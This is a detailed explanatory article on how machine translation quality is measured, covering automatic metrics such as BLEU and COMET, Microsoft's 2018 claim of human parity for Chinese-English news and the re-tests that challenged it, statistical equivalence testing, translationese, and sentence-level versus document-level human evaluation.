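Researchers kept using BLEU despite these problems because they need to test far more versions of a system than they can ask people to read. Hassan and colleagues used it throughout development. Their basic system scored 24.2. Adding training data made by translating English text back into Chinese raised the score to 25.57, a training method that linked the two translation directions raised it to 26.51, and a second pass over each draft raised it to 27.40. They also compared three values of a single training setting, which few teams would pay bilingual raters to do, and got scores of 27.19, 27.07 and 26.98.

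BLEU also always gives the same score for the same output and reference, provided that everyone uses the same version of the program. Even a single human judge, however, often rates the same translation differently the second time.

Comparing versions of one system also avoids much of the reference bias, because two versions tend to phrase most things alike, and a reference that suits one will usually suit the other. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research which found that automatic scores agree better with human judgments when the systems are similar than when they work in different ways. Google's and Microsoft's translators were trained on different data, so their BLEU scores were much less comparable.

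Small differences in BLEU mean little, even between closely related systems. The three best Microsoft systems scored 28.30, 28.18 and 28.07 against the WMT reference, but human raters, on average, ranked them in the opposite order. The raters' scores for the three were not significantly different, so the systems probably did not really differ in quality.

Hassan and colleagues considered comparison with a reference "nearly useless" for strong systems, because a good translation can differ from a good reference in many legitimate ways. They based their claim of parity on the human ratings instead.

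### Learned metrics

Newer metrics are designed to compare meaning instead of wording. The best-known family, COMET, consists of neural networks trained on translations that people have rated. A COMET metric takes in the source, the output and usually a reference, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and predicts the rating a person would give. It can learn that "hosts" and "will be held at" describe the same arrangement. Some versions, such as CometKiwi, need no reference.

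WMT now relies on metrics of this kind for its automatic rankings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combines two learned metrics that use references, one that doesn't, and two language models acting as judges. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, it uses chrF++ instead, because nobody had established that the learned metrics work for those languages. chrF++ counts overlapping characters and words and shares many of BLEU's faults.

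Learned metrics also have a weakness, because developers can build them into the systems they are supposed to judge. A program can generate many translations of a sentence, score each with COMET and keep the one that scores highest. In a variant called minimum Bayes risk decoding, the program treats the candidates as references for one another and keeps the one with the highest average score. Developers can also use the metric as a reward during training.

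Choosing outputs this way raises the metric's score by more than it raises quality. Each score is partly quality and partly error, and the candidate with the highest score will usually have more than its share of both. Suppose that a program generates ten candidates, that their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the metric's errors vary independently by the same amount. The scores then have a standard deviation of

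√(3² + 3²) = 4.24

If quality and error follow the usual bell curve, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.5 points. The share of that gain which is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 9 / (9 + 9) = 1/2

The translations have improved by about 3.3 points, but the measured gain is 6.5. If the candidates were all equally good, the entire measured gain would be error.

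A second metric with unrelated errors would measure roughly the true improvement, which is one reason to combine several metrics. But Kocmi and colleagues warn that learned metrics often agree closely with one another, so they may well make the same mistakes. Some teams had also used WMT's language-model judging method as a training reward. Training on metrics may help explain how Shy-hunyuan-MT topped the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic.

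A large disagreement between metrics can be a sign that a system was tuned to one of them. For English into Czech, a system called Laniqo had the second-best score on XCOMET, a member of the COMET family. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, gave it 69.9 out of 100 and scored more than 25 other systems higher. Using a COMET metric to choose outputs would produce this pattern, but the scores alone don't prove that Laniqo's developers did this.

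### Comparing automatic scores with experts' scores of language models

Word-overlap scores are based on even fewer matches when the task is to give advice, since two good answers to a business problem may share hardly any phrases. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues tested this in *EuroExec*, a benchmark of European business decisions published in August 2026. Experts in fields such as finance and marketing wrote questions from their own experience, then graded answers from six language models on a five-point scale without knowing which model wrote which answer. For 32 of the questions, the researchers also had expert-written answers, which they used as references for BLEU and ROUGE, a related measure developed for summaries. The version of ROUGE they used matches words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

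| Model | Experts' score (1–5) | ROUGE (0–1) | BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 4.15 | 0.43 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3.78 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3.68 | 0.43 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.57 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 3.10 | 0.36 | 2.4 |

BLEU ranked Opus 4.8 first, but the experts preferred Fable 5. Neither automatic measure separated GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, although the experts scored them almost half a point apart. Both ranked Mistral Large last. With only 32 questions, the small gaps in BLEU could easily be due to chance.

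On single items, the correlation with the experts' average score was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The experts agreed with each other about as weakly. When two of them graded the same answer, their scores had a correlation of just 0.29. This comparison favours the metrics, because they were compared with the average of two experts' scores, which is less noisy than one expert's score. Even so, a weak correlation on single items is not enough to discredit a metric.

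The experts' averages are stronger evidence against it, because much of their disagreement cancels out over many questions. Arnal and colleagues estimate that about 100 questions are enough to rank the six models reliably. More questions would also make the BLEU averages more precise, but BLEU would still measure how closely a model's phrasing matches an expert's, which is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

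The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade the answers to all 413 questions in the benchmark. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the gaps between them. It gave Fable 5 a score of 4.54 and Mistral Large 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. Arnal and colleagues say the language model failed to reproduce the subtlety of human judgment, which is a fair criticism if the scores themselves matter. Anyone who needed only the ranking could have got it from the language model, but not from BLEU or ROUGE.

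## Had a machine matched human translators of Chinese news in 2018?

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their tests were more thorough than was usual in the field, and they released their data so others could check it. Several researchers then re-tested the same translations and found that the human version was better. They questioned Microsoft's choice of sentences, raters and human translations, each of which affected the result, but not its calculations.

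### How Microsoft tested for parity

Hassan and colleagues defined human parity in two ways. Informally, a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human one. Statistically, it has reached parity on a whole test set if people's scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for the human ones. A system can meet this standard and still make mistakes, since human translators make them too.

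The statistical definition compares average scores, so a system could qualify even if it were much better than the translator on half of the sentences and much worse on the other half. *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) also points out that conclusions about parity are based on scores averaged over large test sets. Federmann was one of the Microsoft researchers behind the 2018 claim.

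The scores came from direct assessment, which has four steps:

1. A bilingual rater reads a Chinese sentence and one English translation, then moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveys the meaning. The rater doesn't know whether a person or a machine produced it.
2. The researchers mix in translations that they have deliberately damaged, and discard the scores of anyone who fails to mark these down.
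3. They convert each remaining score to a z-score, which corrects for strict and generous raters.
4. They average the z-scores for each system and test whether the differences between systems are significant.

The conversion in the third step is

z = (score − rater's average score) / (standard deviation of that rater's scores)

If a rater's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, a score of 70 becomes a z-score of 0.5. A score of 50 from a stricter rater, who averages 40 with the same standard deviation, also becomes 0.5.

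Because the raters worked from the Chinese source, Microsoft needed people who knew both languages. Its press announcement calls them "outside bilingual language consultants". Hassan and colleagues call them bilingual crowd workers and say little about their qualifications.

The raters scored nine sets of translations, six from machines and three from people. The main human benchmark was the set that professionals produced from scratch for the study. Microsoft's best system, Combo-6, gathered candidate translations from nine neural models and used a separately trained program to choose among them.

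Hassan and colleagues ran the procedure six times, with 15 raters per round and three per sentence. Three rounds used the same sample of sentences, to test whether the scores were stable, and the other three each used a new sample. They based their main result on the three rounds that shared a sample, which gave at least 1,827 ratings per system. Combo-6 averaged 69.0 (z = 0.237) and the from-scratch human translation averaged 68.5 (z = 0.220), a difference that was not significant.

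Combo-6 also scored significantly higher than the other two human benchmarks, the edited Google translation (67.3) and the original WMT reference (62.1). By these ratings, the system matched a good human translation and clearly beat a poor one.

Hassan and colleagues limited their claim to one kind of text and one language pair, and they did not expect it to hold automatically for others, especially those with less training data. Microsoft's announcement repeated most of these cautions. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, described Chinese and English as a "best-case situation" because so much training data exists for them, and said that general news uses fairly common vocabulary. His colleague Ming Zhou said that they still had to test the system on live news. Microsoft was less careful in the headline of *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), a post on its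 translation blog, where it announced "human parity for Chinese to English translations" without mentioning news.

### Why a non-significant difference doesn't prove parity

The statistical definition makes parity easier to reach when the test set is smaller. With only three or four sentences, almost any system would pass, because no statistical test could find a significant difference.

Microsoft had far more than four sentences, but the results of the six rounds don't look much like a tie. The table shows the average z-scores.

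| Round | From-scratch human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, first time | 0.186 | 0.256 |
| Sample 1, second time | 0.233 | 0.225 |
| Sample 1, third time | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Sample 2 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Sample 3 | 0.251 | 0.147 |
| Sample 4 | 0.254 | 0.179 |

The human translation scored higher in five rounds out of six, though never by a significant margin. This is only weak evidence that it was better. A fair coin gives at least five heads in six tosses 11% of the time, and the first three rounds were not independent, because nearly the same people rated the same sentences.

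The choice of sample mattered more. The main result came from sample 1, the only one where Combo-6 was ahead overall. On the other three, the human translation led by an average of 0.07. Hassan and colleagues had a reasonable motive for not pooling the four samples, since z-scores are easiest to compare when every rater has seen the same sentences. But a reader who knows only the main result would think the machine was slightly ahead, when it was behind on most of the material.

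Showing that two translations are about equally good requires an equivalence test, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, Δ. Then they test two hypotheses, that the machine is better by at least Δ and that it is worse by at least Δ. If they can reject both, the true difference probably lies between −Δ and Δ. They usually check this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and seeing whether all of it falls between those limits. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error.

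No formula can supply Δ. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to these methods, gives an example from medicine. Patients with back pain mark their pain on a line 100 millimetres long, and a change of less than 9 millimetres is too small for them to report feeling even slightly better. Translation researchers would need to find an equivalent, such as the smallest difference in score that anyone reading a news article would notice.

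Small limits require a lot of data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number of observations in each group:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

Here Δ is in standard deviations, 1.645 reflects the 5% risk of error, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference is zero. A Δ of 0.2 requires 429 observations per group, and a Δ of 0.1 requires 1,713.

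Microsoft's 1,827 ratings per system seem to be just enough to show equivalence within a limit of 0.1, about two points on the 100-point scale. If all the ratings were independent, the 90% confidence interval would run from 0.04 in favour of the human translation to 0.07 in favour of the machine, so Hassan and colleagues could have claimed equivalence.

However, the ratings were not independent. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) examined the released data in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* and found that the ratings behind the main result covered only 181 different sentences. Excluding attention checks, each system had about 1,630 ratings, or nine per sentence. Nine ratings of one sentence give a good idea of how well the system translated it, but not of how well it would translate others. If the nine ratings carry no more information than one, the interval runs from 0.16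 in the human's favour to 0.19 in the machine's. The real uncertainty is probably between this and the figure that assumes independent ratings, so the data may or may not have been enough.

A limit of 0.1 would also conflict with how Microsoft treated another result. Hassan and colleagues presented Combo-6's 0.096 lead over the edited Google translation as a real win, so they could hardly call a difference of that size negligible when comparing Combo-6 with the from-scratch translation.

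### Half of the Chinese news came from English

Even a successful equivalence test would have applied only to the sentences in the sample, and about half of those were originally written in English. WMT's organisers had wanted one test set for both directions of translation, so they had about a thousand sentences from Chinese news translated into English and another thousand from English news translated into Chinese. Microsoft translated all 2,001 Chinese sentences into English, including those that had been translated from English.

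Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that this made the test easier for machines. Translated text, or translationese, is simpler and more regular than original writing, and it often spells out what the original only implied. A news article translated from English into Chinese should therefore be easier for a machine to translate than one written by a Chinese journalist.

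They found some support for this in the vocabulary. They took equally long samples of about 22,000 words from each half and divided the number of different words by the total. The ratio was 0.193 for the originally Chinese text and 0.171 for the translated text, so the Chinese journalists' vocabulary was about 13% more varied.

Toral and colleagues then recruited five bilingual people to rank three translations of each sentence, one from Microsoft's system, one from Google Translate and the from-scratch human version. The raters covered 49 news articles and made 6,675 comparisons. The researchers converted these into scores using TrueSkill, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. Only the differences between TrueSkill scores matter, so a negative score just means a weaker competitor.

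| Translation | All sentences | Originally Chinese | Originally English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 1.587 | 1.939 | 0.772 |
| Microsoft | 1.231 | 1.199 | 1.059 |
| Google | −2.819 | −3.144 | −1.832 |

The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, while Microsoft's was ahead, but not significantly, on text originally written in English. Translationese can't be the whole explanation, because the human translation was also significantly better on all the sentences together, and about two fifths of those were originally in English. Something else about this test, such as the raters or how the sentences were presented to them, must have helped the human translation too.

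Microsoft's own ratings show the same pattern. Graham and colleagues grouped the 181 sentences by original language and averaged each group's scores.

| Translation | Originally Chinese (92 sentences) | Originally English (89 sentences) | All 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| Google | 48.5 | 60.0 | 54.1 |

The apparent tie combined a human lead of 2.8 points on news originally written in Chinese with a machine lead of 3.8 points on text that had been translated into Chinese from English. The second result matters little to someone who wants to read Chinese newspapers in English. Ninety-two sentences is a small sample, and Graham and colleagues warn against relying on it. Toral and colleagues used more of Microsoft's ratings in a regression that allowed for sentence length and differences between raters, and found a human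 lead of about five points on originally Chinese text. The evidence for this lead was borderline in the full analysis (p = 0.06) but significant when they analysed the Chinese half alone.

Machine translation systems generally score higher when the source text is itself a translation. Graham and colleagues examined the 30 Chinese-to-English entries at WMT in 2017 and 2018, and 28 of them scored higher on text that had first been translated from English into Chinese. The average gain over all 30 entries was 3.56 points. For English into Latvian, the average gain was 18 points. Zhang and Toral also found inflated scores in a study of 17 translation directions, *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*.

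This had done limited damage in the past because WMT compared machines with each other. If every system gains a few points, the ranking stays roughly the same, and Graham and colleagues found that human rankings of the systems usually changed little. Comparing machines with a human translator is different because the human gains less. In the table above, the originally English text raised Google's score by 11.5 points and Combo-6's by 9.5, but the human translation's by only 2.9. WMT stopped using such text in 2019.

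The human translation of the English half may also have been unusually bad. One original headline reads "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). The Chinese version that WMT supplied was clumsy and implied that the loft was doing the makeover. Microsoft's human translator translated this as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which leaves out the loft. Combo-6 wrote "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professional translators in Toral and colleagues' test preferred it.

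Toral and colleagues speculate that the "human" translation was the work of an inexperienced translator, or even a poorly corrected machine translation. A corrected machine translation is less likely, at least from Google Translate, because its output shared far less wording with this version than with the edited one, as measured by BLEU. A hurried or inexperienced translator could explain the loft.

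### Do professional translators judge differently?

The five raters in Toral and colleagues' test were the two professional translators and three researchers whose agreement Läubli and colleagues later reported, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence on this point. These are the TrueSkill scores for originally Chinese text:

| Translation | Professional translators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
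| Human, from scratch | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google | −3.461 | −2.268 |

The professionals rated the human translation well above Microsoft's. The researchers rated it slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. If Toral and colleagues had asked only researchers, they could have announced parity on original Chinese news as well.

The translators didn't know which version was which, which reduced the risk that they would favour human work, and they marked bad human translations down. Both ranked the human version below Microsoft's for the sentence about the loft makeover and for another about an event at the Los Angeles Central Library. In the library sentence, the human translator had left out "downtown" and "history" and changed the viewers into participants. Two of the three researchers rated the human and Microsoft versions of that sentence equally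 good. This fits earlier research on 11 languages, which found that crowd workers give machine translations higher marks than professionals do and correct fewer of the mistakes in them.

With only two translators and three researchers, however, it is hard to be sure that professional training made the difference. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the translators was a native speaker of English and may have been more sensitive to awkward English for that reason alone. The professionals' kappa was 0.254, against 0.130 for the researchers, on the first 18 articles, after which one researcher stopped. Over all 49 articles the gap was smaller, with a kappa of 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the two remaining researchers.

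Graham and colleagues, who also criticized Microsoft, objected that this test had few raters, whose agreement was low, and that it used ranking, which WMT had given up partly because raters agreed so little. They also doubted whether differences in TrueSkill scores were comparable with the results of a standard significance test, since TrueSkill was designed to produce rankings from as few judgments as possible. Toral and colleagues had chosen ranking because it let raters work through an article in order and see the neighbouring source sentences. They noted that at WMT in 2016, ranking and direct assessment had given very similar results.

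### Which human translation is the benchmark?

A machine can only match particular human translations, and these vary a lot. Microsoft's raters had already scored two human translations of the same news more than six points apart. Läubli and colleagues ordered another translation from a different agency, but only of the articles originally written in Chinese. This agency had a native English speaker revise the text, and the reviser edited it heavily to make it fluent.

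Professional translators then compared isolated sentences from the new translation with the same sentences from Microsoft's from-scratch human translation. They judged Microsoft's version more accurate in 56.7% of comparisons and the new one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. Their judgments showed no significant difference in fluency. So the extra editing had made the new translation less accurate than Microsoft's without making it clearly more fluent.

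The professionals also compared the new translation with Combo-6. They preferred the human version by 58.2% to 20.7% for fluency and by 46.6% to 34.6% for accuracy, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. Even with professional raters and originally Chinese text, a company could therefore have claimed parity if it had measured its system against the heavily edited translation and asked only about accuracy, as Microsoft had. The fluency ratings would not have supported that claim.

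The revised translation might well have pleased a newspaper editor. One Chinese sentence reports that executives of the retailer Suning had recently been meeting Apple often to secure enough stock. The revised version reads smoothly but drops "recently", which Combo-6 kept. Many readers wouldn't miss the word, and publishers often ask for this sort of tidying, but anyone checking the translation against the Chinese has to count the change as an omission.

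### How many mistakes did each translation contain?

Ratings show which translation people prefer, but not what is wrong with the other one. Läubli and colleagues therefore had one of their co-authors, a native speaker of both Chinese and English, check 150 sentences in each of three translations. The co-author saw the sentences within their articles, without being told which translation was which. The table shows how many sentences had each type of error.

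| Type of error | Human, from scratch | Human, edited for fluency | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The from-scratch human translation had significantly fewer faulty sentences than either of the others. The edited human translation and Combo-6 did not differ significantly on this measure, but their errors were different. The reviser mostly left things out, while Combo-6's output had wrong words and wrong word order. In a sentence about a factory that had closed, for example, Combo-6 wrote "plant at the end of last year to stop production". An average accuracy score could give an omission and a garbled sentence equal weight, although a reader would notice only the garbled one.

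Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft had also counted errors, and found far fewer. They checked 500 random sentences from Combo-6 and found incorrect words in 7.6% of them, while Läubli and colleagues found incorrect words in 57%. Microsoft's figures for all the error types add up to 25.8%, so at most about a quarter of the sentences contained an error, compared with 79% in Läubli and colleagues' later count.

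One reason is that Läubli and colleagues used only text originally written in Chinese, whereas Microsoft appears to have sampled the whole test set, including the easier half that was originally written in English. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if Combo-6 had made no errors on the English half, its error rate on the Chinese half of Microsoft's sample would have been at most 52%.

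The rest of the gap must come mainly from what each team counted as an error. The co-author who marked errors for Läubli and colleagues was evidently strict, since even the better human translation had errors in 54% of its sentences, twice the maximum for the machine in Microsoft's count. Seeing the whole article would also have revealed mistakes that can't be spotted in a single sentence. The teams' categories differed too. Läubli and colleagues had a separate one for errors that only the context reveals, and they counted some grammatical mistakes as incorrect or missing words, while Microsoft listed ungrammatical sentences separately.

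Because of these differences, 79% and 26% do not estimate the same thing. Microsoft called its count preliminary and used it to find out what to improve, so it did not need to check the human translations too. A claim of parity depends on comparing human and machine translations, and only Läubli and colleagues applied the same standard to both. Their weak point is that they relied on one annotator. Another might have been stricter or more lenient, and someone who works on machine translation may recognise a machine's style even without a label.

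### A larger re-test

The critics had improved on Microsoft's choice of text but used far fewer raters. Graham, Haddow and Koehn tried to answer the objections to both sides in the published version of their study, *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020). They first calculated how many sentences they needed.

The statistical power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Graham and colleagues measured the difference as the probability that a random translation from one source scores lower than a random translation from the other. If the two are equally good, this probability is 0.5. They found the following:

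| Different translations from each source | Power if the probability is 0.44 | Power if the probability is 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 19% | 8% |
| 385 | 82% | 30% |
| 1,540 | 100% | 82% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. A test with 385 translations can detect a moderate difference fairly reliably, but it would miss a small one more often than not. Microsoft's main comparison used 181. The row for 55 represents the number of whole articles in an earlier test by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk. A tie in such a small test would mean very little, but theirs found a significant difference, which makes low power a less serious objection.

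Graham and colleagues then collected new ratings by direct assessment. They used only text originally written in Chinese, and crowd workers scored the sentences in the order they appeared in each article. The 131 workers produced 13,214 scores. The researchers discarded half of these because they came from workers who failed the quality checks. The remaining scores covered about 900 different sentences for each translation.

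The from-scratch human translation averaged 80.3, significantly higher than Combo-6's 76.5. This is the strongest evidence against Microsoft's claim, because it is based on many more sentences than the original result and many more raters than the earlier re-tests. It also shows that professional raters were not essential, since crowd workers could see the difference when given enough suitable text.

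Combo-6 did tie with the edited Google translation, which scored 76.6. This tie is more informative than Microsoft's because it rests on around 900 sentences, although Graham and colleagues did not run an equivalence test. Matching people who corrected another machine's output was a real achievement in 2018, when Google's uncorrected translations were far behind, but it fell short of the parity with professional translators that Microsoft had announced.

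When the workers rated whole articles instead of sentences, the human translation again scored higher, 78.9 against 76.0, but the difference was no longer significant. Graham and colleagues attributed this to the small sample, only about 110 articles for each translation, and did not treat the result as a tie. They also warned that the failure of one system on one test set could not show that no machine had reached human quality. Their re-test also cannot show which of Microsoft's choices mattered most, because they changed the source text, the number of sentences and the amount of context at once.

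## What do whole documents show that single sentences hide?

Microsoft's raters scored each sentence without seeing the rest of the news article it came from, so they could not see some mistakes. For example, a sentence can be good English and a plausible translation but still clash with the sentence before it.

### Mistakes that only context reveals

One Chinese article in the test set is about a festival in Hong Kong. Combo-6, Microsoft's best system, called it the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. As Läubli and colleagues point out, a rater who sees only the second sentence can hardly penalize "Python" as an error, especially without the Chinese text.

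Another article, six sentences long, introduces an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". Läubli and colleagues found three names for it in the machine translation: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader might think these were three products, one of them from a different company.

Pronouns cause similar trouble. In a passage about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, Combo-6 wrote "his family", then "their hard work" and "their parents". Nothing in the Chinese passage shows whether Zhang is a man or a woman, but English needs a pronoun, so the translator has to look outside the passage to find out.

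The meaning of an ambiguous word can also depend on context. *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) shows its English–Czech system correctly translating "magazine" as the part of a gun, apparently because the word "gun" was in the same sentence. If "gun" had been only in the previous sentence, a system that reads one sentence at a time could not have used it to choose the right meaning.

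The right level of formality also often depends on earlier sentences. French has an intimate and a formal word for "you", and a system without context may switch between them mid-conversation. The right choice of connective, such as "however" or "therefore", often depends on earlier sentences too. Läubli and colleagues noticed that the human translator chose these better, but they did not count the cases.

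In one survey, native speakers found that about a third of 300 sentences from reviews, subtitles and literature needed context beyond the sentence itself. Of those, 23% needed more than the two previous sentences. Actual context errors, such as a wrong pronoun or register, are rarer. The co-author who marked errors for Läubli and colleagues found them in 12 of 150 sentences by Combo-6 and 6 of 150 by the human translator, a difference that is not significant.

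### Single sentences against whole articles

In August 2018, five months after Microsoft's announcement, Läubli and colleagues published an experiment testing whether context changed the verdict. They hired professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average to compare Combo-6 with Microsoft's from-scratch human translation. The translators chose the better version or called a tie, without knowing which was which.

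Four translators judged adequacy with the Chinese text in front of them. Four others, all native English speakers, judged fluency from the English alone. Each person judged 50 whole articles and 104 single sentences, all from news originally written in Chinese.

The researchers planted five more articles and 16 more sentences in which they had shuffled the words of one version, leaving only the beginning and end in place. Anyone who failed to prefer the unshuffled version had probably not read both. The researchers replaced one rater who did badly on these checks. The rest missed only 1 of 40 shuffled articles and 5 of 128 shuffled sentences, calling a tie each time.

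| | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Läubli and colleagues applied the sign test, leaving out ties. For adequacy, raters showed no significant preference when judging single sentences, choosing the human version in 86 of 189 comparisons (p = .244). When judging whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version, choosing it in 104 of 178 comparisons (p < .05). For fluency, they significantly preferred the human version for both sentences (106 of 172, p < .01) and articles (99 of 143, p < .001).

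The raters did not agree much. Kappa was 0.32 for the fluency of articles and only 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three conditions. Some of the disagreement came from how they used ties. One adequacy rater never called a tie on an article, while another called ties on 15 of the 50.

Läubli and colleagues were surprised that the human translation did better on fluency than on adequacy, because fluency was supposed to be neural systems' strength. They suggest that machine translations follow the Chinese more literally, and that the adequacy raters, who were mostly native Chinese speakers, may have found that wording less odd.

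### Was context the cause?

A significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences do not prove that context made a difference. If one p-value were .04 and the other .06, the two results would be practically the same. The right test compares the two proportions directly:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ is the human translation's share of decided comparisons for articles (104/178 = 0.584), p₂ is its share for sentences (86/189 = 0.455), and p is its share for both together (0.518). The result is z = 2.48, which is above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the change in adequacy is unlikely to be luck. For fluency, the same calculation gives 1.41, which is below the threshold.

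The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, but they aren't, because more than one person judged each article. The 200 adequacy ratings therefore cover at most 100 articles. This probably doesn't matter much, because the raters agreed so little that a second rating of an article was almost as informative as a rating of a new one.

Differences between the raters matter more. Läubli and colleagues had to discard the sentence ratings of two adequacy raters who had seen articles containing some of the sentences, so the sentence figures come from two people and the article figures from four. Leaving out ties, the two people who count in both conditions preferred the human version in 49 of 85 articles and 86 of 189 sentences. The difference gives z = 1.86, just short of significance.

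Judging whole articles can also widen a gap without any context errors, because each verdict combines several sentences. Suppose raters prefer the human version of a sentence 61.6% of the time, as they did for fluency, and the version that wins more of an article's eight sentences wins the article. If the sentences are independent, the human translation would win 81% of the articles that didn't end in a tie. It actually won 69%, so the fluency results can be explained without any effect of context. Adequacy is different because the machine was slightly ahead on single sentences, and combining them would normally have increased its lead.

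The adequacy result did not recur with another human translation. When Läubli and colleagues compared Combo-6 with a version that an agency had edited heavily for fluency, the share of raters who preferred the machine on adequacy rose from 34.6% for sentences to 41.0% for articles. The share who preferred the human translation rose less, from 46.6% to 50.0%. Context probably hurt Combo-6 in the 2018 experiment, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the errors exist.

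### The Czech system that won in 2018 and lost in 2019

The 2018 WMT contest produced a more striking result than Microsoft's. According to *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18*, a system from Charles University in Prague averaged 84.4 out of 100 for translating English news into Czech, significantly higher than the human translation's 78.6. The organisers still advised against claiming that the machine was better, because raters had seen only single sentences and had reported some badly formed human translations. Each system also had only about 429 ratings instead of the recommended 1,500.

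In 2019, WMT changed its procedure so that raters worked through each article in order, scoring every sentence and then the whole article. The 2018 system was entered again, and this time it scored significantly lower than the human translation on sentences, 86.9 to 91.2. The same raters also scored the sentences in isolation, and Microsoft repeated that test with its own raters. The table shows the human translation's lead in z-scores, which adjust for how strict or lenient each rater is.

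| What raters scored in 2019 | Human lead over the 2018 system |
|---|---|
| Isolated sentences | 0.11 (Microsoft's raters) and 0.22 (WMT's raters) |
| Sentences in article order | 0.24 |
| Whole articles | 0.39 |

Läubli and colleagues report these gaps as 11–22%, 24% and 39%, and take them as support for judging whole documents. The figures are hundredths of a standard deviation, not percentages. Scores for whole articles are also more spread out, which explains some of the increase but not all of it. Between the second and third rows, the gap between the human translation and the worst system grew by 30%, while the gap in the table grew by about 60%.

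Context cannot explain the reversal, however, because the human translation also won in 2019 when raters saw isolated sentences, as they had in 2018. The articles and their human translations also differed between the two years, and WMT had stopped using source texts that were themselves translations. The organisers concluded that they couldn't tell whether the 2018 result came from poor human translations, the choice of articles or the rating method.

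Popel and colleagues, who had built the Czech system, ran a cleaner test with the same 2018 articles and both translations, but let new raters see the surrounding text. The raters also scored adequacy, fluency and overall quality separately. The table shows how often each translation of a sentence got the higher score.

| | Machine higher | Human higher |
|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals, adequacy | 52% | 26% |
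| Non-professionals, fluency | 26% | 48% |
| Non-professionals, overall | 41% | 38% |
| Professional translators, adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Professional translators, fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Professional translators, overall | 32% | 56% |

When raters saw the context, even non-professionals no longer significantly preferred the machine translation overall, and professionals clearly preferred the human one. Yet both groups still thought the machine conveyed the meaning better. Läubli and colleagues found the opposite for Chinese, so seeing the whole text does not always favour the human translator on adequacy.

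Raters found context errors in 11.7% of the machine's sentences and 5.2% of the human ones. When Popel and colleagues left out those sentences, non-professionals scored the machine translation higher overall 49% of the time and the human translation higher 29% of the time. This suggests that the machine lost its lead because of context errors, though leaving out any kind of error that the machine makes more often than human translators would also improve its result.

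### The costs of judging whole documents

The Chinese articles had about eight sentences each, so judging an article takes roughly eight times as much reading as judging a sentence, and the same budget yields far fewer verdicts.

Whole documents are also more tiring to judge than single sentences. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, asked five translators to rate the work from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not at all tiring). They gave single sentences an average of 3.2 and full texts 1.8. She then had eight translators score one sentence at a time with the full text available. They found this less tiring than judging random sentences, rating it 4.62 on average, compared with 3.75 for random sentences.

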